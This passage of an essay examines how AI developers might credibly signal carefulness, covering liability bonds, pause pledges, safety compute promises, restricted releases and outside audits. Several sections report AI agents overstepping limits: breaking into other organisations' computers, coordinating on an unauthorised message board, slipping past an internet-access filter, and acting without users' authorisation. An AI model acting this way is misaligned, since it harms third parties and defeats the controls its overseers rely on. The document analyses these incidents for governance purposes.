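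The sum is a hundred times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages will seldom be constitutional, so American courts could not easily award it. They would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. And the developer would need more than $1 billion in assets, so the judgment-proof problem returns, though at a smaller sum. Compulsory insurance is meant to solve that problem, but only works if insurers are willing to sell it.

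Small accidents and catastrophes may also have different causes. A developer could spend heavily on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the rest, which would lower its expected payments without lowering the chance of catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's 2023 proposal for "foom liability" partly addresses this problem. It would raise damages steeply with the number of warning signs present in an accident, such as an AI system deceiving its owner or resisting control. A developer would then pay most for the accidents that most resemble the feared catastrophe.

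Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are sceptical about the insurance half of such schemes. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they point to cyber insurers, who have had trouble working out which precautions reduce losses and getting customers to adopt them. In Shavell's terms, those insurers couldn't observe care well enough. Insurers of frontier AI have even less experience of claims to learn from, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

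Nuclear power offers a somewhat more hopeful precedent. American law requires the operators of nuclear plants to carry liability insurance. Since 1975, it has also required them to contribute to a common fund if any one of them has an accident that exceeds its cover. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in its rivals' safety, and it can judge their care better than an ordinary insurer could. But the law limits what operators owe beyond the fund, so a similar scheme for AI would leave the worst accidents uncovered too.

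Liability that the law imposes on every developer isn't a signal, because a careless developer can't decline it without leaving the business. The premiums that insurers charge may still provide information. A bond that a developer posts voluntarily would be a signal, because a careless developer would be more likely to lose it. The bond would pay out after an agreed event, such as a serious accident or a broken safety commitment. It would have to be very large. If regulators' trust is worth $10 billion and a careless developer has a 5% chance of triggering the bond, only a bond above $200 billion would deter it from posting one.

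Whether a bond deters a developer also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. In the first example, a careless firm that sincerely believed its failure rate was 1% would readily post the bond of 50. Bonds separate confident firms from doubtful ones, and the confident firms are the more careful ones only if firms judge their own risk accurately. An overconfident firm would soon learn of its mistake from frequent small failures, at its own expense, but not from a kind of failure that happens once in decades.

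### Harm that nobody could pay for

Some researchers and developers think that AI could cause human extinction. Even at $1 million per life, far below the value that American regulators use, damages for the deaths of eight billion people would come to $8,000 trillion. A company that could forfeit $1 trillion could pay 1/8,000 of that.

A bond can separate careful firms from careless ones without covering the full harm. In the first example, the bond of 50 didn't have to match the damage a failure would do. Extinction is a more serious problem than the shortfall, because nobody would be left to collect the bond and the owners would lose everything whether or not they had posted one. Posting a bond therefore adds nothing to what either kind of developer expects to lose from extinction, and a careless developer can offer it as cheaply as a careful one.

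Reputation fails here as it does in Klein and Leffler's last period, because there are no later sales to protect. A developer might reach that point well before any catastrophe if it came to believe that its next system would permanently settle the competition. To deter it, a payment would have to come due earlier, after an event that left a court able to order the payment and a company that still cared about losing the money.

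## Delayed releases, pause pledges and safety spending by AI developers

Large AI developers have held back finished products, promised to stop training if their safeguards fell behind, and set aside computing power for safety research, though they haven't posted bonds against catastrophe. These measures all involve some sacrifice, but they are evidence of trustworthiness only if a careless developer would have sacrificed more, or gained less, by doing the same.

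### Four ways to pay for a signal

Governments face a similar problem when they want a rival to believe a threat or a promise. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two solutions. A government can sink costs, by spending money that it won't get back, or tie its hands, for instance with a public vow that would be embarrassing to break. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in both when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. It incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, but a tied-hands cost only if it later breaks its word.

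The two remaining combinations are instalment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can offset by keeping its word. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. When President Kennedy evacuated military families from Guantánamo during the Cuban missile crisis, the cost was reducible because the evacuation would have been useful if war had come.

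Suppose a developer gains 10 by being trusted, and keeps that gain even if it later breaks its promise. A careful developer keeps the promise, and a careless one drops it after a year.

| Kind of cost | Arrangement | Careful developer pays | Careless developer pays | Net gain (careful / careless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 8 at the start | 8 | 8 | 2 / 2 |
| Instalment | 2 a year for four years | 8 | 2 | 2 / 8 |
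| Reducible | Deposit of 12, returned if the promise is kept | 0 | 12 | 10 / −2 |
| Tied hands | Penalty of 12 if the promise is broken | 0 | 12 | 10 / −2 |

The sunk cost doesn't help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones, as in the introduction's pooling example. The instalments are worse, because the careless developer stops paying and gains more than the careful one. Quek recognises this problem and says a sender who can stop paying may also need to tie its hands. The last two rows work like the bond in the warranty examples. A deposit has the advantage that a developer without assets can't escape it, because the developer has already paid.

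Quek tested how 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017, reacted to each kind of cost. They read that Country X had threatened war over territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
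| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it. Other small costs didn't help, perhaps because choosing a small cost when a large one is available makes the sender look half-hearted. High instalment costs weren't significantly more convincing than no cost.

We can compare these ratings only within a row, because the rating of the same free threat varies by 1.34 points across the four rows depending on the wording. That is more than the effect of any cost except the reducible one. The experiment also measured people's beliefs but not whether those beliefs were correct. A high sunk cost made threats more convincing to them, although a bluffer could have incurred it just as easily, and a careless developer could exploit that.

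*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four kinds of cost to a harder promise, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that AI may change how much power the sender has. A penalty of 12 won't deter a sender who gains 50 by breaking the promise, so an aggressive government could pose as restrained until it had the lead. The sender's type may also change, because new leaders take over or the current ones change their minds. Both difficulties apply to companies, and the second can arise within months.

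### A system card and a delayed chatbot

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. One of their case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card", a long document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The CSET report treated the card as a costly signal of concern for safety, but said the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The report described some of what other companies did in their rush to respond to ChatGPT as frantic corner-cutting. Anthropic, by contrast, trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and kept it off the market until a rival had released something similar. The report called this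 a signal of restraint and classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost.

The revenue Anthropic gave up was arguably a sunk cost. Any loss had already occurred by the time outsiders heard about the delay, so they didn't have to trust the company to keep giving up revenue.

A careless developer would have lost the same revenue by waiting, so Anthropic's delay in 2022 is informative mainly because the company could expect little reward for it. Few people outside the industry were watching Anthropic then, and a careless developer has no reason to give up revenue when nobody will notice. But the lost revenue may have looked small at the time, because Anthropic was a young company with little experience of selling anything, and before ChatGPT nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot. Once a report has praised one delay, a developer can also expect credit for the next, which makes the next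 one less informative.

The system card has a different weakness, which is that readers can't see what it leaves out. A developer with a more dangerous model has more to lose by describing it frankly, but this would be a differential cost only if readers could tell that the description was frank. OpenAI had also waited to release GPT-4, spending seven months testing and adjusting it after training finished in August 2022, but the delay attracted less praise than Anthropic's.

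Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner replied that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased some things better. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the *New Yorker* reported that Altman then set directors against one another to force her off the board.

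The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. The paper was at most one cause of the dismissal. Toner's later account included the complaint that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman's reaction to the paper suggests that he expected regulators to take such comparisons seriously. If he was right, a developer benefits from looking careful even if it is not.

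### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company defined dangerous levels of model capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause development and release if it reached a level without those safeguards in place. The public promise was an attempt to constrain its own later choices, since breaking it would damage the company's reputation.

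The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed this if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was unconditional. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

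The policy first required substantial new safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its latest model would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold but introduced the safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. This counts in its favour, because a careless developer could have used the doubt as an excuse to save the money.

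Anthropic's introduction of the safeguards is weak evidence of its trustworthiness, because they were affordable. In a post about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced them "at reasonable costs". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also records that in the same month the company narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be true, but a promise doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite its terms in the month they start to matter.

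Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that one developer can't control the total risk. If it stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in safety rules, and that no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, and a promise that its maker can adjust at that point doesn't protect against such a change of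 mind.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay for as long as it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic would lose relatively little by delaying in either case, because it would either have time to spare or face rivals that are being careful too. A careless developer could make the same promise and also lose little.

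Conditional promises may still help developers coordinate if each would rather pause than race as long as the others pause. Such developers resemble Farrell and Rabin's stag hunters, who have reason to keep their promises when they expect to be believed. The promises are worth little if each developer would rather race while the others pause, like the business partners who both prefer to slack. Anthropic assumes in its argument that it is a developer of the first kind, but one of the second kind would claim the same.

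The original pledge also fails the test, because publishing it cost almost nothing and the penalty for dropping it was some lost trust. If a careless developer gains 10 units of trust while the pledge stands and loses 4 by withdrawing it before having to pause, it still gains 6 overall. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Some of those frameworks may have improved the companies' conduct, as Anthropic says its own did, but because careless developers can publish one too, publishing one is little evidence that a developer is careful.

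The withdrawal is harder to interpret. A careless developer might have kept the pledge, received credit for it, and later used the exception. Williams and Freund think that this would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risks of its models, and they prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But withdrawing early is also less damaging than being caught breaking the promise later, so careful and careless developers alike had a reason to do it. Williams and Freund initially reacted rather negatively to the change, and one of their remaining concerns is that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, while a report that admits high risk but justifies release won't have the same effect.

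### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both resigned.

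In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received close to that amount. Half a dozen anonymous sources told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use was far below 20%. Leike said publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

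One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its capacity each year. Over four years it would have 1,500 unit-years. Running 20 units for all four years would use 80 unit-years, or about 5% of the total. Using only 20 unit-years over the whole period would take just over 1%. OpenAI could therefore have kept its word while giving the problem a very small part of its resources.

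That summer, five US senators wrote to OpenAI, first asking whether the company planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company also told the senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the whole company. Altman repeated this in a post of 1 August 2024, quoted by NDTV.

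The original announcement partly supports this defence, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If the 20% covers all safety work, OpenAI can count computing power it would have used anyway to keep its products acceptable to customers.

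This was the instalment plan from the first table. OpenAI benefited immediately, including from publicity for an announcement that invited researchers to apply for jobs, but would give up the computing power later, if at all. A careless developer would have gained as much from the announcement and given up less. The signal would have been much stronger if OpenAI had visibly handed over the chips, because computing power was scarce and any chip the team used couldn't train or run a product.

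Scarcity may explain why the team didn't get its chips, but it doesn't excuse the company, because a promise of restraint is supposed to hold even when it is hard to keep. Another explanation is that the company changed. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and didn't return to work after Altman came back. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the problem had existed from the start. If most of the sources are right, some of the people who made the promise may well have meant it but could no longer keep it.

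### Why safety spending reveals wealth first

Outsiders might ignore a developer's promises and look at how much it spends on safety, but the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for a richer company.

Suppose being trusted is worth 3% of a developer's yearly budget. A careless developer counts all safety spending as a loss, so it will spend at most 3% to be trusted. A careful developer wants the research for its own sake and counts only half of the spending as a loss, so it will spend up to 6%.

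| Developer | Yearly budget | Careless developer will spend up to | Careful developer will spend up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $500 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Large | $10 billion | $300 million | $600 million |

If regulators trust any developer that spends $100 million, both large developers spend it and neither small one does, so regulators learn only which companies are large. To tell the careful large developer from the careless one, they would have to demand more than $300 million, which even a careful small developer could not justify. Demanding between $15 million and $30 million would separate the two small developers, but the careless large developer would gladly pay that too.

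An expensive car can reveal its owner's wealth because poor people can't afford it. When a signal is supposed to show restraint, wealth is misleading, because a rich sender may be able to afford the signal without being restrained.

In this example, a share of the budget works better than a sum because any share between 3% and 6% separates careful developers from careless ones at both sizes. OpenAI's 20% pledge was at least a promise of a share. But the share depends on what a company counts as safety. If a careless developer already spends 4% of its budget on filtering spam and abuse, and can count that, it needs to spend only another 1% to reach 5%.

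The example also assumes that only a careful developer values the research, but some safety research improves products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers came partly from alignment research, and it helped make ChatGPT usable. If a careless developer also recovers half of what it spends, its costs are the same as a careful developer's, and no share of the budget spent on safety will distinguish them. Only spending on work with no commercial use distinguishes a careful developer, and outsiders would need to know the business well to identify such work.

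Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. Such a commitment would be easier to check than the goals themselves, but a fixed minimum could soon become a minor expense for a company growing as fast as the leading developers. Competition to spend more could also leave every developer poorer and no more trusted, like the relatives in the Sir Philip Sidney game, although the safety research may be useful in itself.

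### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser. The company said a public release would be too dangerous and instead gave access to about forty companies, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems. The breach is better evidence about Anthropic's control over the model than about its intentions. The complaint in the title is more relevant here, because a company that keeps only the promises it can afford behaves like a careful one until a promise becomes expensive.

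A careless developer might have restricted Mythos for several reasons:

- **Legal exposure.** If criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks, the victims might have sued. A developer with a great deal to lose would want to avoid that even if it cared only about money.
- **Scarce computing power.** A developer that can't serve every customer loses little by turning some away. This doesn't explain the choice of restriction very well, since Anthropic could have rationed the model by charging the public a very high price.
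- **Publicity.** Calling a model too dangerous to release is also a way of saying that it is extremely powerful. A careless developer gains as much from the attention as a careful one.
- **A lead.** Waiting costs less when customers can't buy an equally good model elsewhere.

Anthropic lost sales by restricting access, and the way it did so fits its stated reason. But a careless developer with the same model would have faced the same lawsuits, shortages and headlines, so its net loss from waiting might not have been much larger than Anthropic's. A better test would be whether Anthropic still held its model back to give defenders more time after a rival released an equally capable one, since its lead could no longer explain the restraint. Anthropic stopped holding back the first Claude once the gap had narrowed.

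### Pauses after break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company delayed its largest planned run of that type of training until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

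These pauses took time that both companies could have spent competing. But a careless developer would also have had strong reasons to pause, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

A pause is weaker evidence that a developer is careful when it follows a public incident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any incident half of careful developers would pause for two weeks and only one careless developer in twenty would. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a pause should then be 91% confident that the developer is careful. After a public break-in, perhaps 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would pause, so a pause would justify only 54% confidence. A refusal to pause after the break-in would be more revealing, since it should reduce confidence from 50% to 20%.

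OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training and testing, and all use of its most capable models with outside tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards.

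The first step is weak evidence of restraint, because almost any company would stop a run that had gone wrong. The wider pause is better evidence, since a careless developer would have been more likely to fix the filter and carry on. But legal exposure could also explain the pause, which weakens this evidence. A senator had already opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating several AI companies for weeks. Outsiders also had no independent proof that the training had stopped, partly because monitoring computing power is technically difficult.

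Anthropic's summer pause came six months after it dropped its general promise to pause, so the pledge wasn't necessary for a pause, at least when an incident had made one prudent. The pledge was meant to cover a long pause without such an incident while rivals went ahead, and neither company has yet made one.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model sometimes did things in internal tests that its users hadn't authorised.

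A developer gives up more by shelving a finished model than by briefly pausing training, because it has already paid for the model and gets no sales in return. A lead over competitors is also a weaker explanation here than for Mythos. Anthropic had released a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, six days before the report, so OpenAI risked losing customers by waiting.

But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A business that lets it handle payments or customer records could suffer serious losses and blame OpenAI, which was already under investigation. Even a careless developer would have released the model only if it expected sales to outweigh those losses, and after the summer's break-ins it might well have expected the opposite. The decision would be stronger evidence of restraint if the defect had threatened only people who weren't customers and so couldn't take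 their business elsewhere.

The reported reason also came from OpenAI's own tests, whose results outsiders can't inspect. A developer whose new model was disappointing or too expensive to run would have an incentive to say it had held the model back for safety.

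## Outside audits of AI developers

OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would be easier to believe if someone outside the company had checked its tests. An outside auditor can examine confidential evidence and report a conclusion without releasing all of it. How informative that conclusion is depends on how often the auditor would reach it about a careless developer.

### What a pass is worth

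Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful developers pass an audit 95% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time. Of 100 developers of each kind, 95 careful ones and 60 careless ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 61%. If careless developers passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 90%.

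This calculation does not include the audit's price. An audit that takes fifty experts a year is no better as evidence than a questionnaire if careful developers are equally likely to pass either one, and careless developers are too. A high fee could in theory keep careless developers from applying, because they are less likely to pass. If passing is worth 10, taking the lenient audit is worth 9.5 on average to a careful developer and 6 to a careless one, so a fee of 7 would deter only the careless one. But real audit fees are tiny compared with what regulators' trust is worth to a large developer.

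Fear of exposure is a more realistic deterrent. Suppose the auditor publishes every failure, and a failure costs the developer 20 in lawsuits and lost contracts. A careless developer then loses 2 on average by taking even the lenient audit (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), while a careful one gains 8.5. If developers can suppress bad reports, the careless one gains 6 and applies. The auditor's right to publish therefore affects who applies as well as what the public learns. (The penalty can't consist only of lost trust. If everyone believed that only careful developers applied, they would put a failure down to bad luck, and a careless developer would have nothing to fear.)

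A developer that can hide failed audits can keep commissioning new ones until it passes. If each of five independent auditors passes 10% of careless developers, a careless developer has a 41% chance of passing at least one audit. If half of all developers are careful and each auditor passes 90% of those, a reader who sees one published pass and doesn't know about the other four audits will be 90% confident that the developer is careful, but the correct probability is 71%.

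Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, lists agreeing to independent audits among the signals AI developers can send. She asks how hard it is to send each signal without behaving as it implies, and whether the signal will remain informative once companies know how they benefit from sending it. For instance, a developer that knows an auditor's questions can train its model to answer them. Some evaluators therefore hide the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a system in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts helps less if the model can recognise a test.

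### When silence is bad news

If audits are voluntary, outsiders also have to decide how to interpret a developer's lack of one. Grossman's argument about sellers and boxes of apples applies here, and the economist Paul Milgrom published a similar one the same year, 1981. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and any developer can prove its score for free. If all of them kept quiet, regulators would assume the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would do better to prove its score. The same reasoning then applies to the developers that are still silent, as it did to the silent stags, so regulators are right to treat silence as a sign of a low score.

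The argument weakens when proof is costly. If proof costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent. Regulators then assume that a silent developer scores 10, which is also what a developer at 20 would have left after paying for proof. At a cost of 30, developers below 60 stay silent, including some fairly good ones, and at a cost of 50, no developer proves its score.

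For AI developers, the main burden of an outside audit is disclosure rather than the auditor's fee. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* points out that the information needed to show that a project is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. It also suggests that neutral auditors could reduce this burden by vouching for a claim without sharing all the evidence. Brundage now leads AVERI, an AI auditing organisation launched in January 2026. AVERI's first framework defines four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, according to MINT Research.

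The argument also fails if outsiders don't know what a developer could have proved. A developer that passes three tests out of ten can publish only those three results. Readers will assume it failed the other seven if they know about them, but otherwise they will think it passed everything. An auditor can partly fix this by publishing a list of what it asked to see and what the developer refused to show.

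### Auditors in Gujarat

Developers who choose their own auditor may choose a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half the plants at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned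 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and their auditors often invented results. Those plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors reported that 73% of these plants emitted soot and dust from their boiler chimneys at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges' repeat readings put only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the repeat readings showed 59%.

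The table covers all the pollutants that Duflo and colleagues compared. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the highest possible share of correct passes.

| Auditor | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat visits | Correct passes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the plant | 85% | 56% | 66% |
| Assigned under the new rules | 67% | 62% | 92% |

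Under the old system, a pass raised the regulator's confidence in a reading from 56% to 66% at best. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. They had reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

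Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues can't tell which part of the reform had the largest effect because they introduced the parts together, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor more work if there were repeat visits but no assignment.

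Auditing an AI developer is harder than auditing chimney emissions. Chimney dust has a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so a second team can easily check the first team's readings. Nobody has an equivalent measure of a developer's restraint, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The most prominent outside investigation of an AI developer so far followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let three researchers examine the incident at its offices. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six.

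They couldn't read all the records in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The investigators still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised. A company seems unlikely to pay for that conclusion. But OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack secret, since Hugging Face had already disclosed it, and refusing an investigation would have looked terrible. The disclosure argument implies that a careless developer in that position would also have let investigators in.

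An investigation of one known incident also can't show how many others there were. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but a court can order a company to hand over records that it would not have shown to an investigator it had invited.

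In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes them as having been closely involved with METR's report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but if employees share Balesni's interpretation, an auditor will learn less from interviewing them, even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason to dismiss all three.

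### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. They would have the same kind of access as an employee and could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who stays for months can look for problems nobody has reported yet, which a six-day investigation of a known incident can't do.

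METR is the only organization in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

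OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), along with extracts quoted by thezvi, give the terms for those two assessors.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
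|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | What Anthropic approves |
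| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has cleared to talk | Two reports. OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected internal tests, test transcripts and safety documents | Results on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |

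METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one very large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

In all these cases the developer chose the evaluator. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce isn't accepting payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing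 pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a test that Faculty fails.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious temptation that the Gujarat auditors faced. It doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because a developer can also reward evaluators with access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, though the two organisations haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position has some reason to avoid displeasing the developer, even if nobody at either organisation mentions it.

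Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

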